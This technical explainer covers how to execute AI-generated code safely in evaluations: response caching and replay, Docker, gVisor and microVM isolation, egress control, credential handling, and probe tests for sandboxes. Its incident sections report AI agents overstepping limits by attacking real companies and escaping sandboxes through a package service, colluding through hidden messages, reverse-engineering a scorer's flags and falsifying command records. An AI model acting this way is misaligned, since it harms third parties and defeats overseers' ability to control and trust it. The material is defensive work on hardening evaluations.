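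The two steps can run on different machines. A local model usually needs graphics processors, while ordinary processors are enough to run the programs it writes. Hugging Face's *Multilingual Code Evaluation LeaderBoard Guide* splits the work this way, with execution inside a Docker container. The separation also improves security, because untrusted code never runs on the machine that holds the model or the API key. In the BigCode instructions, the container has read-only access to the file of saved programs.

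Cerebras's *Downstream Validation using BigCode Eval Harness* describes an example in which Llama 3 8B writes answers to HumanEval on Cerebras hardware and the BigCode harness then runs them on an ordinary processor. The model solves 22 of the 164 problems (13.4%). Cerebras calls the sandbox optional for the execution step, which is poor advice for untrusted code.

The example's result file can also mislead anyone who reads it later. It names the model as codeparrot-small and the temperature as 0.2, but Llama 3 8B wrote the answers, and by default Cerebras's software always chose the most likely token. The execution step did not receive this information, so it filled in its own defaults. Cerebras tells users to ignore that part of the file, but it would be safer to store the model's name and settings with each saved program and copy them into the results.

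This method suits tasks with a single answer. An agent cannot write all its commands first and run them later, because its second command depends on the output of the first.

### Response caching

A response cache stores each reply under a key calculated from the request. If a later request has the same key, the cache returns the stored reply. Otherwise, the harness calls the model and stores the new reply. The key is often a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the request changes. NVIDIA's cache, for instance, uses SHA-256. Response caching is different from the prompt caching that providers offer, which reduces the work of reading a repeated prompt, but the model still writes a new answer.

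The key should include everything that could affect the reply. According to UK AISI's *Caching*, Inspect uses five items:

- the model's name and the web address of the service
- the full message history
- the number of the repetition, which Inspect calls an epoch
- the generation settings, such as temperature
- the available tools and the rule for choosing among them

The epoch number lets evaluators cache repeated attempts. If they want 100 answers to the file-saving task, the prompt and settings are the same every time, and only the epoch differs. Evaluators can remove the epoch from the key, but the cache would then return one stored answer for all 100 attempts. The model would appear consistent, with an unsafe rate of either 0% or 100%.

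A model name like gpt-5.5 is an alias that the provider can point to a newer version. If that happened, the cache would keep returning the old version's answers. UK AISI advises using a dated name, such as gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. Inspect discards stored replies after a week by default, so an outdated answer usually doesn't last long.

*Response Cache*, the documentation for another harness's cache, describes a key that includes a fingerprint of the task, so editing the task's settings file leads to fresh calls. The cache also does not store empty replies. This prevents a brief fault at the provider from becoming a permanent answer, but it could distort refusal rates. Some of Claude's refusals contain no text, so every run would resend those requests while reusing the stored replies to the others. A resent request might be answered this time, so the refusal rate could only stay level or fall from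 run to run.

### Replay and why it breaks for agents

A cache collects replies one at a time, often over several runs. Replay answers the harness's model calls from a complete recording of one earlier live run, which is useful for repeating that run after changing the harness. If the new version makes the same requests and receives the same replies, any difference in the result comes from the harness or the sandbox.

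A replay needs a rule for requests that are not in the recording. Strict replay stops with an error, while permissive replay calls the live model and continues. *mock.rs*, on Docs.rs, contains the replay code from harn_vm, a program for running agents. Its lookup function returns nothing if it finds no recording, so another part of the program has to handle the request.

The key in the same code includes too little information. It covers the model's name, the messages and the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), but leaves out the temperature and the tools. A developer could remove one of the agent's tools and still get a recorded reply that uses it.

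For an agent, the main difficulty is that the sandbox's output becomes part of the prompt. Suppose an agent's first command in the file-saving task lists the upload folder with each file's creation time. The harness creates a fresh folder for every run, so the times differ between runs, and so does the agent's next prompt.

| Step | Recorded run | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| First request | The task | The task, so the recorded reply matches |
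| Model's reply | A command to list the folder | The same command, from the recording |
| Executor's output | notes.txt, created 10:02:17 | notes.txt, created 14:45:03 |
| Second request | The task, the command and the output with 10:02:17 | The task, the command and the output with 14:45:03 |
| Second reply | A new command from the model | No recorded reply matches |

Strict replay stops here, even though nothing important has changed. Permissive replay sends the request to the live model, which may choose a different second command. If it does, every later request contains the new command, so the remaining recorded replies are unlikely to match. The run has then been live since the second turn, though the evaluator may still think of it as a replay. The log should record whether each reply came from the recording or the model.

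Temporary folder names, process numbers and the order in which a program lists files can all change between runs, just as timestamps can. The best remedy is to make the sandbox produce the same output each time, for instance by giving the files fixed dates.

Where that isn't possible, the harness can leave the changing parts out of the cache key. LangWatch's agent-testing tool lets developers name inputs that its cache should ignore, such as a timestamp. This is easy when the timestamp is a separate input, but when it appears in the free text of a command's output, the harness has to find and replace it. Leaving parts out can also hide a difference that matters. In LangWatch's example, the function fetches the current weather, so a cache that ignores the time could return yesterday's weather.

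The harness should remove these details only from the copy it uses to calculate the key. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, returns an error if earlier turns of a conversation have changed, so a permissive replay that rewrote the real messages might fail as soon as it called the model.

Another solution is to record the tool results as well, which harn_vm can do. When the agent repeats a command with the same inputs, the program can return the recorded output with its old timestamp, so the next request matches. No code runs for that command, so the replay no longer tests the executor or the sandbox, but it is still a good way to check the agent loop and the log.

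### What saved generations can show

Saved model outputs are most useful when evaluators find a mistake in the scorer. In October 2026, UK AISI fixed two of Inspect's standard text scorers, which had given full marks whenever their text cleanup left the expected answer empty. Anyone who had saved the model's outputs could rescore them without calling the model again.

Suppose evaluators have stored 100 file-saving programs, and the original scorer marked 20 of them as unsafe while the repaired one marks 26. The programs are the same, so the whole difference comes from the change in the scorer. If the evaluators had generated 100 new programs, some of the difference could have come from chance. They should still read the programs whose verdicts changed, because a repair can introduce new mistakes. UK AISI also recommends caching model outputs when working on a scorer, partly because the outputs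 then stay the same between scorer versions.

What evaluators can correct after a run depends on what they saved. With the executor's report, they can correct a labelling rule without running anything. With the extracted code, they can add a new hostile file name to the test and run the programs again. To correct the code extractor, they need the raw replies. The BigCode harness's `save_generations` option stores only the code after processing, so if the extractor chose the wrong block, the right one can't be recovered from the saved file.

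Saved generations also let another team audit a result by running the same programs in its own sandbox and comparing the verdicts. The saved programs are still untrusted code, and the log itself can be dangerous. When Inspect retries an evaluation from a log, it runs the task and scorer code named in that log, so UK AISI tells users to retry only logs they trust. In October 2026, it also stopped Inspect's rescoring command from loading a scorer file solely because the file is named in a log.

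Saved generations can't show how a new model would behave, or how the old one would respond to a new prompt. If evaluators add a warning about hostile file names to the task, they need new generations. They also need a new run if they move an agent to a stricter sandbox, because the saved transcript shows what the agent did when a command succeeded, and it might have done something else if the sandbox had blocked that command.

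An evaluator can't learn how much fresh answers would vary by executing the same programs again. If 20 of 100 independent answers are unsafe, the standard error, a measure of how far the rate might be off by chance, is √(0.2 × 0.8/100), or 4 percentage points. Running each program five times produces 500 results but only 100 answers. Treating them as 500 separate answers would give a standard error of 1.8 points, less than half the true figure.

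## What separates generated code from the host machine?

The UK AI Security Institute describes isolation along three axes. Tooling isolation limits which tools a model may use and whether it can run code. Host isolation keeps code from escaping the sandbox or damaging the host machine. Network isolation controls which other systems the code can contact. An evaluation can be strict on one axis and relaxed on another, so the institute expects technical leads and the senior staff responsible for an evaluation to agree on the right level case by case.

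A mistake on the tooling axis can let generated code bypass a strong sandbox. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, a tool's own code runs in Inspect's main process. If a researcher writes a new tool for running Python and forgets to send the model's code to the sandbox, that code runs alongside the harness and its API key.

The file-saving task uses no tools and needs no network, but the harness has to run the function the model writes. Safety therefore depends mainly on how well the sandbox isolates that code from the host machine.

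### What the operating system can restrict

Linux restricts programs through several separate mechanisms, which container tools such as Docker combine. Each prevents a different kind of failure.

Namespaces limit what a program can see by giving it its own process list, file tree and network settings. Without them, generated code could find the harness among the running processes and stop it, or open another attempt's files. A user namespace can also map root, the administrator account inside the container, to an ordinary account on the host, so a program that escapes has no administrator rights there.

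Control groups limit how much of the host's resources a program can use. With a memory limit, the kernel kills a program that keeps claiming memory in an endless loop before the host runs out. A process limit stops a program from endlessly starting copies of itself, which can freeze a machine even if each copy needs almost no memory. A processor limit stops one attempt from slowing down the others.

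A sleeping program uses almost no processor time, so none of these limits ends it. The executor also needs a wall-clock time limit, which it has to enforce from outside the sandbox. When time runs out, it has to stop every process in the container, since the program may have started others. Killing the `docker run` command isn't always enough, because the container can keep running without it.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, documents its evaluation system Hawk in *Isolation Levels*. Hawk gives a sandbox at most 30 seconds to shut down, because a deleted sandbox could otherwise occupy its machine indefinitely.

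Linux divides root's power into about forty capabilities, such as changing network settings or loading code into the kernel. Most generated programs need none of them. If the container drops them, even a program running as root can't reconfigure the host. At Hawk's `strict` level, root keeps only six. That level also stops programs from gaining privileges they did not start with. Otherwise, they could do so through helper programs, found on a typical Linux system, that run with root's rights no matter who starts them.

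A system-call filter, called seccomp on Linux, blocks system calls that the task doesn't need. Linux has more than 300 system calls, and an ordinary program uses a few dozen. If the kernel code for a rarely used call has a flaw, the filter can block the call before that code runs. But the filter checks only the type of call and its numeric arguments. It can't read file names, so it can't distinguish a harmless save from one that writes outside the upload folder.

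A read-only filesystem stops a program from changing the Python installation or the libraries in the container. This matters most when several attempts share a container, because an altered library would affect every later attempt. By default, Hawk's `strict` level leaves this setting off and lets programs run as root.

### Docker settings for the file-saving task

With Docker, settings like these would suit the file-saving task. The amounts are only examples.

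| Setting | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| `--read-only` | The program changes Python or its libraries |
| `--tmpfs /work:size=64m` | The program fills the host's disk (its working folder is in memory and holds 64 MB) |
| `--user 1000:1000` | The program runs as root |
| `--cap-drop ALL` | The program uses one of root's separate powers |
| `--security-opt no-new-privileges` | The program gains extra rights through a helper program |
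| `--memory 512m --memory-swap 512m` | The program uses up the host's memory, or the disk space that Linux uses as spare memory |
| `--cpus 1` | The program slows down other attempts |
| `--pids-limit 64` | The program floods the host with processes |
| `--network none` | The program sends data to other machines |

The list has no time limit because `docker run` has no option for one. Docker applies its standard system-call filter by default. The `--privileged` option turns that filter off and restores root's powers, so anyone reviewing a configuration should look for it first.

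The upload folder and the marker files around it must be inside `/work`. If the marker files were in the read-only part, Docker would block the stray write that the scorer checks for, and the flawed function would appear safe.

These settings protect the host only if untrusted code can't change them. A benchmark's own code often chooses the sandbox's configuration, and that code may come from a stranger. METR tells developers to assume that such code can bypass every check in the program that runs the evaluation. Hawk therefore has Kubernetes, the software that starts containers on its cluster, check each container again and reject any that breaks the rules. The earlier checks remain because they give users quick, helpful error messages, but METR doesn't count them as protection against malicious code.

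### When the chosen sandbox is missing

Some frameworks offer several ways to run code, and these vary widely in how well they protect the host machine. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for building agents from small language models. Its code executor can use Docker, Firecracker or a subprocess. A subprocess is another process on the same machine, and it normally has the same rights as the program that started it unless the framework restricts it.

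A harness with several isolation options needs a rule for when the chosen one is missing, for instance on a laptop without Docker. Switching automatically to a subprocess keeps the run going, which is convenient for developers testing their own code. It is a bad default for untrusted code, because the results may look normal even though the code ran on the host. The four prepared answers to the file-saving task could all receive the right verdicts. The unchecked function would still write outside the upload folder and be scored "unsafe", but the file would be on the researcher's own disk.

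Hawk's `strict` level will not start if it can't apply one of its controls, and the error message names the setting responsible. It does allow some substitutions. If Hawk chose one of Amazon's Nitro microVMs and the task can't run in one, Hawk may use gVisor instead and record the reason in its log. It does not switch if the user asked for Nitro by name.

Users can also weaken the sandbox deliberately. None of Hawk's hardened options can pass a graphics processor (GPU) through to the sandbox, so `strict` rejects tasks that need one unless the user sets `allow_gpu`. With that setting, the part of the task that uses the GPU runs in an ordinary container, and root's six remaining capabilities act on the host's kernel. METR suggests compensating in other ways, such as removing internet access or using a dedicated machine.

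Inspect's `local` option runs commands in the same file system as the evaluation. UK AISI's *Sandboxes* says to use it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox. Hawk rejects this option at every level because the model's commands could access the harness's files and login credentials.

Whatever rule the harness follows, it should log the type of sandbox each attempt actually ran in, because the configuration file shows only the type the evaluator requested.

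### One request to open a file

Suppose the function in the file-saving task opens a file called notes.txt. Python turns this into a system call that includes the file's path. What happens next depends on which kernel receives the call.

When a program in an ordinary container tries to open a file, its system call goes to the host kernel. A filter checks the type of call, then the kernel follows the path through the container's file tree, checks the program's permissions and opens the file. Double dots in the path can't lead outside that tree. But the host kernel is still processing input from an untrusted program, so a flaw in the kernel code might let the program take control of the kernel, and through it the host and every other container on the machine.

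gVisor's *Security Model* gives the project's purpose as additional defence against untrusted programs that exploit kernel bugs. gVisor intercepts the call and passes it to the Sentry, an ordinary process that does the work of a kernel. The Sentry follows the path through its own version of the file tree. If it needs a real file on the host, it makes its own request to the host kernel, and a filter limits the requests it can make. An attack written for a flaw in Linux therefore meets different code. To reach the host, an attacker would normally have to take over the Sentry and then find a second flaw that the Sentry's permitted calls can reach.

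*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the 2021 OpenAI paper that introduced HumanEval, describes a sandbox for running unreviewed Python programs against tests. The researchers used gVisor because containers can share resources with the host, and they added firewall rules to restrict network traffic.

In a Firecracker microVM, the program has a complete Linux kernel to itself. This guest kernel receives the call, follows the path and opens the file. The host is involved only when the guest kernel reads from or writes to its virtual disk. The guest kernel requests blocks by number, and Firecracker, a process on the host, finds them in a file that holds the disk's contents. The host kernel never interprets the name notes.txt. An attacker who takes over the guest kernel is still inside the microVM and needs a second flaw, either in Firecracker or in the host's support for virtual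 machines, to get out.

These differences can mislead someone who inspects a sandbox from the inside. METR notes that under gVisor, some interfaces that an ordinary container locks look open, and the system-call filter looks off. The interfaces are gVisor's imitations, so using them doesn't affect the host. The filter applies to the Sentry from outside. METR advises evaluators to judge an escape test by whether the code reached the host.

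### What a separate kernel costs

When Amazon released Firecracker in 2018, it advertised a start-up time as short as 125 milliseconds and about 5 MiB of extra memory for each microVM. A sandbox also has to load the task's software, which can take much longer. Hawk can run sandboxes in microVMs through Kata, an open-source system that gives containers their own kernel. The first sandbox with a large image on a new machine can take a few minutes to start because Kata has to copy the image to the microVM's disk, but later ones start normally.

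Monitoring can slow a sandbox more than the microVM itself does. METR timed a loop that started one small program after another on half a processor. The loop started about 35 programs a second on Kata's most restricted network and about 410 on its open network. Both networks use the same kind of microVM, but on the restricted one each program has to wait until Kata has recorded its start. With eight loops running at once, the combined rates were about 190 a second on the restricted network and 360 on the open one, and with 64 loops there was no difference. This kind of recording therefore slows a program that runs many small steps in sequence, such as a software build, much more than it slows parallel work.

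Memory limits are also harder to set for a microVM. In Hawk, the limit has to cover both the guest's memory and the memory the host uses to cache the guest's disk. If the task writes a lot to disk, the total can exceed the limit even though the program is using little memory. The host then kills the whole microVM. The harness should record this as a sandbox failure, since it isn't evidence about the program.

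Some software doesn't work in the stronger sandboxes. For example, 32-bit programs don't run under Kata, and a web browser's built-in sandbox fails in Hawk's Nitro microVMs. Failures like these can affect scores, so evaluators should run the reference solutions in the same sandbox that the live model will use.

A separate kernel makes it safer to give an agent certain tools. An agent that builds containers needs a Docker daemon, the background program that creates and controls them. If the agent could use the host's daemon, it could control other containers on the host. In the microVM sandboxes that the University of Cambridge describes, the agent gets a daemon inside the microVM and can't see the host's containers or processes. It can see the project's files, but not the rest of the host's file system.

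### Five products on one host

In the preprint *AI Code Sandboxes*, Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026) tested five sandbox products on the same Linux machine with default settings. Each product relies on an engine, the software that isolates the code. Three of the engines run microVMs, one is gVisor, and one is runc, which Docker uses to start containers.

They first counted the different kinds of system call each engine made to the host kernel under a light and a heavy workload. The light workload ran a trivial command 100 times, and the heavy one did the same with a Python program that loads two data-analysis libraries. They then checked whether code inside each sandbox could reach 14 risky kernel features, each associated with a family of past attacks. Finally, they ran 28 probes for details about the host, such as its processor model and disk serial numbers.

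| Product | Engine | Type | Kinds of host system call (light / heavy) | Risky features reachable, of 14 | Host details revealed, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arrakis | Cloud Hypervisor | microVM | 5 / 8 | 12 | 1 |
| e2b | Firecracker | microVM | 13 / 13 | 7 | 0 |
| microsandbox | libkrun | microVM | 22 / 25 | 11 | 0 |
| gvisor | runsc (gVisor) | userspace kernel | 33 / 41 | 5 | 2 |
| daytona | runc | container | 57 / 62 | 11 | 10 |

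Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that the three types of engine "separate cleanly on every architectural axis". The system-call counts support this. Under both workloads, all three microVM products made fewer kinds of system call than gVisor, and gVisor made fewer than the container. The types ranked in the same order on the probes for host details.

The counts of risky features do not separate the microVM products from the container, because the microVM products range from 7 to 12 and the container has 11. gVisor has the lowest count of all, although it was in the middle on the other two measures. Two microVM products can differ more from each other in this count than either microsandbox or arrakis differs from the container.

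The sample is also too small to establish a difference between types. It has only one container product and one gVisor product, so the results don't separate the effect of the engine type from the effect of each product's settings. This is a particular problem for daytona, which starts its containers in Docker's privileged mode, removing the standard system-call filter and other protections. Users can't add five of the seven protective layers studied without changing daytona's source code. The figures of 57 and 11 therefore describe one weakly configured container, and a container with the settings listed above might do considerably better.

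The system-call counts show only what the engines did during ordinary work, but a hostile program would try to make an engine do something unusual. The engine's filter is a better guide to the maximum number of kinds of call it could make. Firecracker used 13 kinds and its filter allows 55, while gVisor used 33 and its filter allows 84. Microsandbox used only 22, but its engine had no filter, so the low count does not show that an attacker would be limited to those calls.

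### Why a reachable feature is not a way out

A feature counts as reachable in this study if a kernel passes the request on to the code that handles it. An attack also needs a flaw in that code that is still unpatched in the kernel in question. Even then, other restrictions may stop the attack. Andronchik and Lokhmakov did not attempt any exploits, so their counts don't show that code can escape from any of the five products.

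The risk to the host also depends on which kernel contains the feature, so sandboxes with equal scores can carry different risks. Daytona and microsandbox both score 11, but programs in daytona use the host kernel, while programs in microsandbox use the guest kernel in their own microVM. An attacker who took over the kernel would control the host under daytona but would still be inside the microVM under microsandbox.

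The configuration of e2b's guest system seems a more likely explanation for its low score than Firecracker's strict filter, which the paper credits. That filter limits the calls that Firecracker makes to the host, but the guest kernel answers the program's own calls before Firecracker is involved. Guest configuration also affects the count in arrakis, where one of the 12 reachable features results from the product's default guest setup. Removing that feature would reduce the count to 11.

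For the two years to May 2026, the study found four published vulnerabilities in runc, all of which could let code affect the host to some extent. gVisor had three, none of which could affect the host beyond revealing information. Cloud Hypervisor had two, one of which might lead to an escape. Firecracker also had two, and both might let code cross into the host, even though Firecracker had the strictest filter in the study. One was in the code that imitates a hardware device, and the other was in the program that sets up Firecracker's confinement. A filter on system calls can limit the damage from such flaws, but it doesn't prevent them.

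The Linux kernel had about 3,500 published vulnerabilities in the same period. Many would be irrelevant to a given sandbox, but a container is exposed to every flaw in the host kernel that its programs can trigger. In a microVM, the same flaw usually affects only the guest kernel. This is a better argument for a separate kernel than any difference between the engines' own vulnerability counts, which are too small to show which engine is safer.

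The paper reports finding no published vulnerabilities in libkrun, the engine under microsandbox, but rightly does not treat this as evidence of safety. It also reports finding no public fuzzing of libkrun (automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to find flaws), so perhaps few people have looked for vulnerabilities. gVisor has continuous fuzzing with public results. Firecracker has none in its public repository, although Amazon may well fuzz it privately.

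Fuzzing programs can't find bugs unless someone runs them. Cloud Hypervisor has 18, but its public test system only checks that they compile. One of them covers the component where an outside auditor found, by hand, a serious vulnerability that was published in May 2026.

### How long patches take to arrive

A strong engine helps less if the product uses an old version of it. The developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor almost always released a fix on the day they announced the vulnerability. gVisor's developers released fixes for four recent vulnerabilities between 165 and 458 days before the public announcement. Most of the delay comes after the fix is released, while products adopt the new version.

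In May 2026, arrakis was still using a version of Cloud Hypervisor that it had adopted 471 days earlier. Cloud Hypervisor's developers had published 12 releases since then, two of which fixed serious vulnerabilities. The first fix had been available for at least 90 days, and the second, which addressed a potential escape, for at least 7.

Self-hosted e2b had kept the same default version of Firecracker for 399 days. A fix for one of Firecracker's potential escapes had been available for at least 44 of those days. E2b had published two newer Firecracker builds that month, but the default settings didn't use them, and neither included the fix. The Firecracker version in e2b's cloud service isn't public, so customers can't check it.

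The other three products were up to date. Microsandbox adopted new versions of its engine every one to three months, and gVisor's users get fixes from its regular releases. Daytona gets runc from Docker's packages, which included every runc fix from the two-year period, so its patches were current even though its isolation was the weakest of the five products. Arrakis used a microVM but was missing two important fixes.

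How a user installs the software can also affect which security fixes the host has. Someone who ignored daytona's instructions and installed runc from Ubuntu 24.04's standard archive would not get the fixes for three vulnerabilities announced in November 2025, because Ubuntu's maintainers judged the fixes too intrusive to adapt to their older version. Evaluators should therefore record the host's engine version in the log and compare it with the latest security release before a major run.

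## How are the network, secrets and scorer protected, and how is this checked?

A separate kernel makes it harder for a program to take over the host, but it doesn't restrict access the evaluators have given the program. Code in a microVM with an open internet connection can send files to outsiders without attacking anything. Code can also use any API key the harness has passed to it. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's red team, treats control of outgoing network traffic as mandatory for coding agents and a separate kernel as only recommended.

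### Denying network access by default

Traffic that leaves the sandbox is called egress. The safest rule is to block all egress except to the destinations a task needs. Blocking only a list of bad destinations is weaker because it fails whenever the list is incomplete. The file-saving task needs no exceptions.

The code also must not be able to change the rule. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a scheme from March 2026 that scores the strength of each sandbox layer from 0 to 4. A rule scores 1 if programs can ignore it, as with a setting for sending their traffic through a filter. It scores 2 if programs can't get around it but an operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if the kernel enforces it and nobody can undo it once it applies. The top score is for structural protection, which would presumably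 include having no network connection.

Many tasks need something from outside the sandbox, most often software packages. Evaluators can supply these through a mirror, an internal server that holds copies of public packages. A mirror that only serves stored files adds little risk. But some mirrors fetch missing packages from the internet on request, so a sandbox with no connection of its own can still cause internet traffic. A mirror that several sandboxes share may also carry information from one to another.

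The same concerns apply to every other permitted service, including DNS. Installing the packages in the container image before the run is simplest, because the sandbox then needs no mirror. If the agent has to choose its own packages, evaluators can give each sandbox a read-only copy of the mirror that can't contact the internet.

### Keeping credentials outside the sandbox

In Inspect's design, the API key for model calls stays with the harness. UK AISI's Engineering Playbook also describes a separate layer between researchers and model providers, which lets an organisation audit the calls and control their cost.

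Code in the sandbox sometimes needs a service that requires a login. Harnesses often pass the login in an environment variable, a named value that any program in the container can read. NVIDIA recommends supplying secrets without sharing them with the agent. For example, a program outside the sandbox can hold the login and add it to approved requests.

This prevents the code from copying the login, but the code can still misuse the service through approved requests. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, therefore separates what an agent can reach from what it may do there. In its example, the rules specified which service an agent could call but not whose reservation it could act on. If each attempt has its own short-lived login with narrow rights, a leak does less damage, and the service's log shows which attempt was responsible.

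### Keeping answers and the scorer out of reach

In the file-saving task, the function needs the hostile file names but not the expected results. A small program inside the sandbox can call the function, while the scorer compares its output with the expected results outside the sandbox. This is safer than running the function and the complete tests in one process, where generated code could read or change the tests.

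Everything that comes out of the sandbox is untrusted input, including any success message. If the scorer is a language model, the output may contain instructions aimed at it. The harness also needs to limit the amount of output, or an endless stream of text could fill its disk.

Copying files out of the sandbox can cause the same flaw that the file-saving task tests for. If the harness saves each file under a name the program chose, a name containing ".." could make it overwrite a file on the host. The harness should therefore choose the names itself.

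### Destroying the environment

After every attempt, the executor should copy out the logs and then destroy the sandbox. NVIDIA recommends controls on a sandbox's lifetime because code and secrets otherwise accumulate in it. Destroying the container doesn't remove what an attempt left elsewhere, so evaluators also have to cancel the attempt's logins and clear any shared caches or folders it could write to.

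### Anthropic's open connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent has to break into a machine on a practice network and retrieve a secret string, the flag. Anthropic believed the practice networks had no internet access and told the models so in its prompts, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the evaluation environment, had left the machines with an open connection.

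Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six such runs. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data, and continued after recognising that the company was real.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application, but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

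Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began. It promised to monitor more transcripts and check its vendors more rigorously. According to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, the company also temporarily halted training.

Anthropic considers the incidents more a failure of the harness and its operation than of alignment. That convincingly explains how the models reached the internet, since nothing blocked their access, but it is a less convincing account of the four runs in which Opus 4.7 kept attacking a company it had recognised as real.

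### OpenAI's package service

OpenAI's August technical report describes research containers that were not supposed to contact the internet directly. They got software from an internal package service, and some could also view web pages through a controlled cache. OpenAI expected this setup to allow the necessary installations without giving agents general internet access. But the package service could send requests to the internet, it had flaws that nobody knew about, and many workloads shared a single login for it.

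In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving each other messages in the package service, and by 26 May some had reached the internet through it. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit software flaws, and advised that the run didn't need to stop.

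The package service crashed on 4 July, and OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared login from new workloads and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on 41 of its production dataset workers, obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. They also misused an outside user's account at one service and a customer's container at another. By 19 July agents had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't link it to its own agents until 20 July.

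Host isolation failed as well. On 9 July, two agents separately gained administrator rights on the virtual machine around their sandbox. One of them then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network rules blocked it, and it got out only by exploiting the package service, which the rules permitted.

On 19 July, agents running a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service's storage and used it to regain administrator access. Destroying each container after its run would not have prevented this, because the material was outside the containers.

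OpenAI responded by blocking ExploitGym, removing the package service from the research environment and requiring microVMs there. At first it also blocked all outgoing traffic from that environment. Its new design has two independent layers of network control, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. OpenAI is adding regular automated tests of these controls and tools for stopping an evaluation quickly.

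### How the agents attacked the scorer

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

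Each ExploitGym agent had to submit a flag as proof that it had exploited its target. Within hours of making contact, the agents worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could have produced valid ones without exploiting anything. They did not do this because they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version of the benchmark had no such check, so the cheat would probably have worked. If the harness had generated a random flag for each attempt, there would have been no formula to discover.

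OpenAI says the agents attacked Hugging Face to look for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and note that many had already concluded that their own tasks were impossible. OpenAI's figures fit this second account. In its tests, no model has solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Broken tasks can therefore be a security problem as well as a scoring problem, because an agent with no legitimate way to succeed may start looking for weaknesses in its sandbox.

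The agents also looked for ways to falsify their records. In at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, roughly 7%, the record showed one command when a different one had run. Wijk and colleagues found only small tests of this, though they may have missed subtler cases. OpenAI, however, reports that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Both statements may be true, because a log can accurately record what a sandbox returned even if the sandbox returned something false. The scorer therefore needs evidence collected from outside the sandbox, such as the contents of the sandbox's disk after the program has stopped.

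OpenAI chose the period the investigators examined, 26 June to 13 July, and had the right to redact non-public information. The investigators state that, except where their report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits, and they relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. They did not check OpenAI's own report, so they have not independently confirmed its account of the events in May or the later changes.

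### Sending harmless probes through the executor

Anthropic's case was a misconfiguration, because a restriction that everyone assumed was in place did not exist. In OpenAI's case, restrictions existed, but agents got past them by exploiting unknown flaws. The shared login and the missed warnings made matters worse. Simple tests before a run are good at finding misconfigurations.

A stub generator is a convenient way to run these tests. It returns small, harmless programs, called probes, instead of answers to a task. Each probe attempts something the sandbox should forbid. The probes run in the same sandbox as a live model's programs and should target only things that belong to the evaluators, such as their own server or a fake key.

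| Probe | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Connect to the evaluators' server outside the sandbox | The connection fails and the server records nothing |
| Search the environment variables and readable files for a fake key stored with the harness | The key isn't there |
| Open the file that holds the expected answers | The file doesn't exist in the sandbox |
| Upload a marker to the package mirror and look for it from a second sandbox | The upload fails and the second sandbox finds nothing |
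| Write outside the upload folder, then print "verdict: safe" | The verdict is "unsafe" |
| Leave a file and a running process behind | The next attempt finds neither |

A probe can fail even when the sandbox doesn't block it, for example because the evaluators' server is down. Evaluators should first run each probe in a test environment where the access is allowed and confirm that it succeeds. They should also try an action the sandbox is supposed to permit, such as installing an approved package, to check that the restrictions haven't broken the task.

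A direct probe is much more likely than a few extra live runs to find an open connection. Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 1 in 23,500). At that rate, 1,000 more live runs would have had about a 4% chance of revealing the problem. A single attempt to connect to an outside server from an affected machine should have revealed it immediately. Anthropic lists careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented the incidents.

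The probes have to run in the environment that will host the evaluation, even if it belongs to a partner company, and again whenever the configuration changes. OpenAI warns that security gaps often result from human error or from several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks.

### SandboxEval and its trial on Dyff

SandboxEval, by Rabin and colleagues, is a suite of 51 tests written in Python for Linux sandboxes. The researchers tried it on Dyff, an open-source platform for assessing AI systems.

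| What the code tries to do | Tests | Result on Dyff |
|---|---|---|
| Read system information, such as processor details and environment variables | 10 | Mostly available, but sensors, other users and other users' processes were hidden |
| List folders and their contents | 6 | Available |
| Read file owners, permissions and other attributes | 3 | Available |
| Create, move or delete files | 7 | Write access only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
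| Read, change or run files | 6 | Many system files readable, but write access only in `/tmp` and `/proc` |
| Change file ownership or permissions | 4 | Denied in the system folders |
| Communicate with the outside, for example by email | 8 | Denied |
| Carry out dangerous operations, such as filling the disk or shutting down the system | 7 | Denied |

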